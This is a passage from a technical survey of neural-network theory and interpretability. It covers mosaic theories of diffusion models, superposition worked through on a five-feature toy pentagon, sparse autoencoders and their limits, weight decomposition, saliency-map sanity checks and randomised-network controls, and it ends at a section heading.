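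To find out what the design contributes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the networks removed noise. A network in effect represents each image as a sum of wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas, then keeps the strong patterns and shrinks the weak ones. An ideal method of this kind would multiply a pattern of strength c by c²/(c² + σ²), where σ is the noise level. With σ = 1, it would keep 99% of a pattern with strength 10 but only 20% of one with strength 0.5. The networks used similar wave-like patterns even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, which is strong evidence that the tendency to use them is built in.

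Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, went on to predict individual images. They considered two limits that convolution places on a network. Each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the input around it, and the network treats a patch in the same way wherever it occurs. They then worked out the best possible noise removal under these limits:

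- With neither limit, the network copies training images.
- If it only has to treat all positions alike, it copies training images but can shift them.
- If each pixel can only depend on its own patch, different parts of the picture can follow different training images.
- With both limits, any part of the picture can follow a patch from anywhere in any training image.

The last case produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches, so nearly all are new images.

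Kamb and Ganguli computed these mosaics from the training images, without training a network, and compared them with the output of trained convolutional networks that started from the same noise. On four collections of small images, the theory accounted for between 94% and 96% of the variation in a typical image's pixels. It also reproduced a well-known fault of image generators, the wrong number of arms or legs. Late in the process, patches are small and distant parts of the picture no longer influence each other, so a limb can form in one place regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

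This theory predicts a network's response to a new input more precisely than any other explanation in this section. But the result is for small convolutional networks, and Kamb and Ganguli had to adjust one setting, the size of the patches at each stage, to match the theory to those networks. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on this theory, also requires patch size to be specified. On CIFAR-10, the theory explained less of the variation, about 77%, for networks that also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. Those layers seem to help turn a mosaic into a coherent object, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

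### Which explanations can be true together

The mosaic theory combines two of the four explanations, the weighted vote of training examples and the structure of convolution. Because of convolution, the vote compares patches instead of whole images. The other explanations also overlap. A hierarchy of parts is a short description of a large set of images, so learning one is a way of finding a simple rule, and shared filters make certain rules simple for a network to express. Zhao describes deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each of which has found a real mechanism under its own assumptions. Of these explanations, only the weighted vote with a fixed kernel has clearly failed a test, and it failed as an account of how deep networks learn hierarchies.

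The main open question is what kind of simplicity networks are biased toward, and whether that bias comes from the architecture or from gradient descent. Cagnetta and colleagues have done part of an experiment that could answer it. They changed the rules of their artificial task so that no low-level group was more common with one label than with another. The new rules are about as short to write down as the old ones, so a general bias toward short descriptions should still lead networks to learn them. Yet deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

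Either the architecture doesn't favour these rules, or it does and gradient descent can't find them. Drawing weights at random until a network fits the training examples could distinguish the two. With two labels and two features to choose from at each level, the changed task is the parity problem, and three levels give eight on-or-off inputs and only 256 possible examples. If a random network had an even chance of getting each answer right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws. The networks found this way could then be compared with networks trained by gradient descent on the same 20 examples. If the randomly drawn networks are right more often on the other 236, gradient descent is the obstacle. If both do no better than chance, the architecture favours something narrower than short descriptions, probably rules for which each part of the input gives some clue to the answer.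 Repeating the comparison with the original hierarchical rules would show whether gradient descent contributes anything when those partial clues are present.

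## Superposition: the theory that features share hidden units (2020 to 2026)

A network can learn sensible features and still have hidden units that are hard to interpret individually, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested that such mixing saves space, an idea they called superposition. Dogs and cars, for example, rarely appear at the same spot in a photograph, so the same units can represent both with little confusion. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, because each feature is a direction across many units and the directions overlap.

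### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1, which makes the idea hard to test there. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy network whose features they chose themselves. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The hidden layer has fewer units than there are features, and the network has to reproduce its input:

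output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W compresses the features into the hidden units, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ then reconstructs each feature by multiplying each hidden activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the results, which is a dot product. The bias and the ReLU remove small leftover values. Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, and the experimenters weighted errors on some features more heavily than others.

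The best-known example has five features and two hidden units. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and spaced them evenly in a pentagon. Larger versions produced triangles, tetrahedra and more complicated shapes, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026).

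### Five features on two units

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Each feature has a direction of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. The table shows the values the network computes when feature 1 is active alone and when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each active feature has a value of 1.

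| Feature | Angle | Sum, only 1 active | Output | Sum, 1 and 3 active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network outputs a somewhat weakened value for it and correctly outputs zero for the other four. When features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs zero for both and a positive value for feature 2, which is inactive. But neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, raise each other's sums by just enough to offset the bias, so the network outputs exactly 1 for both.

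We can compare this with a network that reproduces two features perfectly and always outputs zero for the other three. The next table gives the total squared error for each number of active features, averaged over all combinations with that number.

| Active features | Pentagon | Two kept, three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
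| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Sharing is much better when one feature is active, slightly better when two are, and worse when three or more are. With all five active, the directions cancel out and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 90% of the inputs with anything active have exactly one active feature, so the pentagon is much better overall.

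It also produces the mixed responses that people see in the hidden units of real networks. If feature 1 points along the first hidden unit, that unit's activations for the five features are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, so anyone inspecting it alone would conclude that it responds to all five.

### How wide a layer has to be

Two features can even share one unit. Suppose the unit's activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both are active. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, this readout accounts for 99% of the variation in each. The best linear readout accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. The number of features that fit in a layer therefore depends on how they are read out.

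Suppose there are d features and no more than k are active at once. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading them. If one fixed set of weighted sums has to recover every combination to within a small error, the layer needs a width of roughly

k² × log d.

The alternative is to search, separately for each input, for a short list of features that explains the activations. For suitable directions, this needs only about

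k × log(d/k).

Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the first width but only about doubles the second. The total number of features matters much less. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the first width, so the number of features active together is the main limit on sharing.

The second method's search takes many steps, while the next layer of a network computes only weighted sums and a ReLU. Some researchers have therefore argued that a network couldn't use features that only a search can recover, but this argument still needs an experimental test.

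### Storing features and computing with them

A hidden layer also has to produce new features, which turns out to be more expensive than storing old ones. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) studied networks that take many on-or-off features and compute a list of ANDs, such as "A and B" or "C and F". Storing n such answers takes a width that grows only with log n, provided few are on at once. Computing them takes a width of at least about

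√(n × log n).

The reason is a counting argument. The n ANDs can be listed in n! orders, and specifying one order takes about n × log n bits. A layer with m units has about m² weights. If each weight holds only a few bits, m² must be at least about n × log n. Ignoring constant factors, a layer needs about 4,500 units to compute a million answers but about 20 to store them. The bound applies to a design that can produce any of the orders with suitable weights, so a network for one convenient order could be smaller.

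Kaarel Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed how a layer can use shared units to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. Each unit adds up a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of them are on. The value of "A and B" can be read by averaging the units that receive both A and B. Other pairs sometimes activate the same units, but these errors average out when few inputs are on. The proof guarantees this for a width that grows with the eighth power of log d, where d is the number of input features. For a million features that power is about 25 billion, so the theorem has little bearing on networks of practical size. But since random weights already make every AND readable, researchers who can read an AND from a layer haven't shown that the network uses it.

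It is less clear that training finds such solutions. A network with 50 hidden units seemed to compute a separate ReLU for each of 100 features, but a follow-up study found that its advantage came from an extra term in the task set-up and disappeared when that term was removed. In a third study, a network trained with squared error handled only 50 of the features. Training with higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more heavily, did lead features to share units. With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the task, the architecture and the loss together, which makes it hard to predict what a large network does.

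### Other reasons for tangled units

A unit can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. If two features each have their own unit and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions. Each feature's direction must overlap with another's, and a single readout must be able to recover all the features.

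Units can also become polysemantic by chance. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks that had at least one unit for every feature, so no sharing was necessary. Some units still became polysemantic, because the random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for two features and a penalty on activity then kept them together.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a large trained network. The most suggestive evidence comes from the early layers of language models, where Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found units that each respond to several unrelated two-word phrases. The summed activations of three such units distinguished one phrase almost perfectly from the other word pairs they tried. Superposition predicts this, but they didn't try to show that the layer held more features than units.

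The theory also has to fit the finding by Bau and colleagues that concepts line up with single units far more often than with random mixtures of units. The toy network does not predict this, because its hidden layer has no ReLU and every rotation of the pentagon works equally well. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit directions special. Real layers may therefore represent some features on single units and spread others across several.

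### A possible cause of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by many small changes to pixels that add up in one weighted sum. Overlapping features allow the same thing to happen inside the network. Suppose an attacker can move each of the five inputs to the pentagon up or down by a small amount ε. Raising features 1, 2 and 5 and lowering 3 and 4 increases the sum for feature 1 by

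(1 + 2 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.809) × ε ≈ 3.24ε.

Without overlap, the increase would be ε. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in their toy networks, which became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed.

In 2025 Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. In their toy networks, the number of features per unit and vulnerability were almost perfectly correlated. Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is weaker. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, but other differences between the versions could also explain it. Leonard Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in another way and found that it can rise as a network becomes more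 robust.

Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly, with small networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then score each class. If E holds the weights into the narrow layer and w_a and w_b are the readout directions for classes a and b, the change of a given size that most favours a over b points along

Eᵀ(w_a − w_b).

Anyone with the weights can therefore predict the best attack. Attacks found by the usual search pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The success rate of attacks made for one network and used on another rose from 5% to 98% as the structure of the data pushed the two networks towards the same arrangement of directions. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed.

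This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples in small networks. Superposition can't be the only cause, because the digit classifier with no hidden layer, and so no hidden features to overlap, still misread 99.9% of the altered digits. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues found only correlations, which became stronger as they narrowed the layer before the output.

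### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, it might be possible to find the directions and read those instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder attempts this without knowing the features in advance. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations x and rewrites them using a long list of learned directions, called a dictionary. For each entry i, it computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i),

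where e_i and b_i are the weights and bias that detect the entry. It then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F,

where d_i is the direction of entry i, F is the number of entries and c is a constant. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|),

averaged over many inputs. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second makes every active entry cost something. The lengths |d_i| are there to prevent cheating, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every f_i and lengthen the directions to match.

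The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. When feature 1 is active, the hidden activations point along its direction with length 1. A dictionary with the five correct directions can reproduce them using entry 1 at a value of 1, for a penalty of λ. Using entries 2 and 5 at 1.618 each would give the same activations but a penalty of 3.24λ, so training favours entry 1, the correct answer.

When features 1 and 3 are both active, the activations point exactly along feature 2, with length 0.618. The penalty is 0.618λ for entry 2 alone and 2λ for the two correct entries, so the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the toy network. The penalty also shrinks correct values. For a single feature, the value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9 for a feature whose true value is 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by determining whether an entry is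 active separately from estimating how active it is.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to a language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion sets of activations. Some entries corresponded to Arabic script or to DNA sequences. The researchers could check these fairly strictly, because they could list the characters in Arabic script, for example, and calculate how much more likely those characters were when the entry was active.

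Earlier work had not shown whether the method works on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active for each word or word fragment.

| Entries in the dictionary | Never active in a sample of 10 million word fragments |
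|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

One entry in the largest dictionary responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Other entries corresponded to brain science, sarcasm and errors in computer code, and many worked across several languages. When the researchers raised or lowered the activity of an entry, the model's writing changed in ways that fitted the label. This is stronger evidence than a list of examples, because it shows that the entry affects what the model does.

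Templeton and colleagues picked these entries partly because they were easy to describe, so they don't show what a typical entry is like. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The researchers say that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

### Learned features in vision models

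Researchers have used sparse autoencoders less on images than on text. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the difficulty of applying them to images to the lack of ready-made units like the separate words in text. They also criticise the common practice of showing what a feature responds to with photographs that activate it above a chosen level. These photographs tend to lie just above that level, so a slightly different level can give quite different examples.

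As an alternative, they draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × s(x)),

where p(x) is how likely the picture x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. With β = 1, a picture with an activation of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely, compared with one where the feature is inactive. An image generator produces the samples. Zhou and colleagues applied this to DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Because the examples come from a generator, however, they also depend on what that generator considers a natural image.

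Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study how well people can predict where a feature is active in a photograph. In most of their models, the autoencoder turned a layer of 768 units into 7,680 entries. Earlier studies had shown people example images for a unit and asked which of two new pictures also activated it. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with examples that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but people scored 60% for one network, apparently by ruling out the wrong picture. The effect differed between networks, and correcting for it reversed the ranking of two of them. The new study therefore asked people to click where they expected the feature to be active.

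The finding that a model's performance doesn't predict its clicking score is uncertain because it rests on only six models. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which could easily be chance in such a small sample, but the small sample could also hide a real relationship. The correlations with performance on image classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in a scene) were all negative, so it remains possible that more capable models are somewhat harder to read.

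A better predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which correlated at 0.91 with the clicking score. People understand a feature more easily if it responds to one spot, such as a wheel, than if it responds faintly to most of the scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 on the clicking test, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. This suggests that training could make features easier to read, although the two models also differ in other ways.

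### What a dictionary leaves out

One way to judge a dictionary is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the model. Researchers often report the result as a percentage of "loss recovered", which can make the reconstruction seem better than it is. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 2, rises to 13 when the layer's activations are erased, and is 3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, but an increase in loss from 2 to 3 is very large for a language model.

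In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in July 2024, Bushnaq converted such losses into the amount of computation needed to train an equally good model. By this measure, a model with a typical reconstruction inserted at one layer performed like one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. The best result Bushnaq knew of, from a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4, was about a tenth. Another researcher replied that dictionaries could still be useful and that people should judge them by how much they help with particular tasks. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a tool, but a weaker defence of it as a route to a full explanation.

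Bigger dictionaries help up to a point. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the share of the variation that remains unexplained with

0.186 + 2.708 × F^(−0.317),

where F is again the number of entries. This gives about 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million, and the curve levels off near 19%. The last figure is an extrapolation, and a different kind of autoencoder might do better. Training the dictionary to preserve the model's output, rather than the activations themselves, cut the added loss by more than half in another study. The simplest version of this training, however, gave different entries when it started from different random weights.

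Entries also change with the size of the dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" entry that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary may simply show more detail, but the loss can also reward splitting when there is no detail to find. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tried artificial data with only two true features and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

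The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in what an entry responds to. Suppose one feature represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short", with directions of length 1 at right angles. Both features are present when the word is "short", and the penalty for two separate entries is 2λ. A single entry that points in the combined direction has length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "S" entry that responds to words starting with S except "short". David Chanin and colleagues found such an entry in Gemma 2 2B. It did not respond to "short", and a separate entry for that word carried the information about its first letter. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for the "S" entry would miss the exception.

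Researchers can count how many features an autoencoder finds when they know the features in advance. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders found 7% to 9% of them, nearly all common ones. This test is harsh because the directions were random, and real features probably have more structure.

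Models trained on chess moves are a more realistic test case in which the correct answer, the position on the board, is known. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for simple classifiers trained on the same activations to detect each piece. For a network with random weights, the dictionary score was 0.01. The dictionaries therefore capture real information about the board, but not all of what the activations contain.

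### Curves, elephants and the size of things

Some features may not be single directions. In several language models, the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in a two-dimensional part of the activations. Changing the position on a circle changed the models' answers to questions about dates, so the models use these circles to answer them. A sparse autoencoder can cover the circle of days with seven entries, one for each day, but the entries don't show that Monday comes after Sunday. Other researchers reply that a circle could also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, in which case the separate entries might be correct.

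Bushnaq raised a different problem, which would remain even if every feature were a direction. A hypothetical model describes 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the "size" direction, which the model also uses for houses. The activations equal both a sum over animals and a sum over attributes. Adding the two sums would count everything twice, so no dictionary can include all 1,050 features with the values that the circuits use.

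One reader objected that an elephant in this model is a bundle of attributes, and that a good dictionary should list only those. Bushnaq answered that the circuit for facts about elephants would then appear to have about fifty connections, although it reads a single direction. The example is imaginary, and nobody has established how often real models work this way. But it suggests starting with the weights and working out which directions they read.

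### Taking the weights apart

Overlap also makes the connections between features misleading. Suppose a later unit is used to detect feature 1, so its two weights match that feature's direction in the pentagon. The unit will also appear to have a connection of 0.309 to features 2 and 5, and one of −0.809 to features 3 and 4, although those connections serve no purpose. In a toy model that Olah and colleagues studied in 2025, the accidental connections were often as large as the useful ones, so no size cut-off could separate them.

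Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed splitting up the weights instead of the activations. The parts should add up to the original weights, each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with features in superposition. But it was slow and sensitive to its settings, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, acknowledged. Their cheaper version writes each grid of weights as a sum of very simple pieces:

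W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v and writes the result along u. If an input is at right angles to v, the piece does nothing, so it could be removed for that input. There can be more pieces than the grid has rows or columns, which leaves room for overlapping features. In the animal example, one piece could read "elephant" and another "size" without conflict, because only the weights have to add up.

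*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026), extended the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. For each input, an extra network estimates each piece's importance as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1, and the model's output should stay the same. Removing any combination of pieces with g = 0, fully or partly, should therefore not change the output.

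The combinations matter because two pieces could cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 5, which shows that it matters. The 2025 version chose its multipliers at random, while the new version searches for those that do the most damage.

The result was 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 were ever in use. The number in use stayed about the same when the researchers allowed half as many pieces or four times as many. This is encouraging, because a count that doesn't depend on the researchers' settings is more likely to reflect the network itself. When they tried transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes, the number of active entries grew with the size of the dictionary. They also used the pieces to edit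 by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

So far, the method has worked only on models much smaller than those with large public dictionaries. It also doesn't fully pass its own test. Shi and colleagues point out that after 320 steps of searching, one could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

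## Testing whether an explanation of a network is true (2018 to 2026)

Dictionaries of features and pieces of weights are short enough for a person to study, but they are approximations and may be wrong. A ReLU network also has an exact explanation, which a computer can write out in a moment, but it is almost no help for any network of useful size.

### An exact sum for every image

For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on and passes its total along, or off and outputs zero. If we know which units are on, we can delete the others. What remains is a stack of weighted sums, which reduces to a single one. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights v,

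score = vD(Wx + b) = (vDW)x + vDb,

where D is a grid with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The part in brackets, vDW, is a list with one weight for each pixel. Deeper networks need one such grid for each hidden layer.

The three-by-three bar network has three hidden units, so it has at most 2³ = 8 on/off patterns. In the table, L, M and R are the numbers of black pixels in the left, middle and right columns.

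| Units that are on | Score | Images with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 326 |
| Left only (middle and right are similar) | L − 0.5M − 0.5R − 1 | 61 for each unit |
| Left and middle (other pairs are similar) | 0.5L + 0.5M − R − 2 | 1 for each pair |
| All three | −3 | 0 |

Together with the cut-off of 0.75, this is a complete account of the network that a person can read. But the six clean bars produce only four of these patterns, because each vertical bar turns on one unit and the horizontal bars turn on none. Someone who studied the network using only those six images would miss the three patterns that let images with two full columns through.

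With 300 hidden units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The 60,000 training images in MNIST can produce at most 60,000 of them, though many of the others may never occur. A new digit can easily produce a pattern, and therefore a weighted sum, that nobody has examined. A change to the image too small to see can also switch a unit on or off, and the sum is then no longer valid.

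### Saliency maps

Any one of these sums can at least be drawn as a picture. The weight on a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel got slightly brighter, and backpropagation can compute this rate for any network. A picture of these rates is the simplest kind of saliency map, an image meant to highlight the pixels that mattered for the answer.

Plain maps tend to look noisy, so researchers invented many variants. "Gradient times input" multiplies each rate by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients uses the average rate along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer.

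For a long time, people mostly judged these maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple control. If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They took an Inception network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input.

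The plain maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. They still showed the outline of a bird after several steps, but which pixels counted for or against the answer had become essentially random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Several kinds of map still highlighted the digit, although its shape was unrelated to its label.

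Gradient times input shows an MNIST digit whatever the weights are, because the background has a brightness of zero, and zero times any number is zero. In convolutional networks, the on/off patterns have a similar effect. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring copies of a unit are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, some copies are on and others are off, so the value changes. The resulting map resembles the output of an edge detector, which needs no neural network. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map will naturally assume that the network's output depended on the bird.

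*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and a mere outline may look much the same, so the original test couldn't always distinguish them.

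Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is good either, because a map that changed arbitrarily with every weight would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized, and took this as a sign that they show what the model responds to.

### The same tools on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and copies with random weights.

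A dictionary has far too many entries for people to check, so researchers often use a language model. The model reads examples of text that activate an entry and writes a description. It then gets new examples with some words marked and predicts from the description whether those words activated the entry. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

The scores did measure something, because they fell almost to the level of guessing in another control, which gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, a word always starts with the same code. The random layers probably preserve enough of this code for the autoencoder to find an entry for that word, and "responds to the word *dog*" is an accurate description that is easy to check.

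The entries from random and trained models differed in a way that the scores did not measure. In the random models, most entries responded to one or a few words at every layer. In the trained models, entries in later layers were less tied to particular words. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and in the chess experiments, dictionaries from trained networks scored far better than those from random ones. This result is therefore stronger evidence against a popular way of scoring dictionaries than against the dictionaries themselves. A random network would be unlikely to pass the test in which researchers raised an entry's activity and the model's writing changed to match the entry's label.

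*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects failures of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain. These spots appeared because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

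The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised networks and compute

p = (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so 20 can be enough for a test.

One example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer, a simple classifier trained on BERT's activations told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But it didn't do significantly better at any layer than at the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. A review that contains the word "terrible" is easy to classify even after random layers have processed it, so the classifier's success doesn't show that BERT computed the sentiment.

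Some findings remain after this control. In a small Pythia model, a classifier given only the codes for place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After the codes had passed through randomised layers, it accounted for about 38%. The classifier did clearly better with the trained model's last layers than with the randomised ones, so training had added some geographical information to what was already in the codes.

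Researchers use different controls to answer different questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, such as partly trained networks and random rotations of a layer's activations. (Bau and colleagues used a control similar to these rotations in 2017, when they compared single units with random mixtures.) The paper also recommends that researchers specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations fit equally well. These recommendations don't apply to exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas rather than test them.

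### Several explanations that all fit

An explanation can easily outperform a random network even when other explanations do equally well. Suppose a network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change any answer, so this test supports both the explanation that the output comes from A and the explanation that it comes from B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

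Two more experiments can show which explanation is right. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out an explanation that includes only A, which leaves only the explanation that both units contribute. This example comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. We know where to intervene in it, but in a large network we would also have to find the right interventions.

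Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR (exactly one of two inputs is on) and has two hidden layers of three units each. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including

(x or y) and not (x and y)

and

(x and not y) or (y and not x).

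To find out which one the network used, the researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every unit in each part as a logical step. A unit can have more than one interpretation, depending on where the line between "off" and "on" is drawn. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x + y) has an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It computes "x or y" if "on" means anything above 0.5, but "x and y" if "on" means anything above 1.5. On average, each of the 85 parts had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

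They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for parts of the network that behaved like their steps. This stricter test replaces an activation with the one from a different input and checks whether the output changes as the method predicts. Both methods passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to parts of the network.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

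XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A large network has many more units but also many more tasks, and nobody knows which affects the number of explanations more. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the job of those layers.

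Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations, as long as they all work. Having several matters more when people use one to predict how the network will respond to unfamiliar inputs, because explanations that lead to the same predictions in every case tested so far can lead to different ones in the next.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

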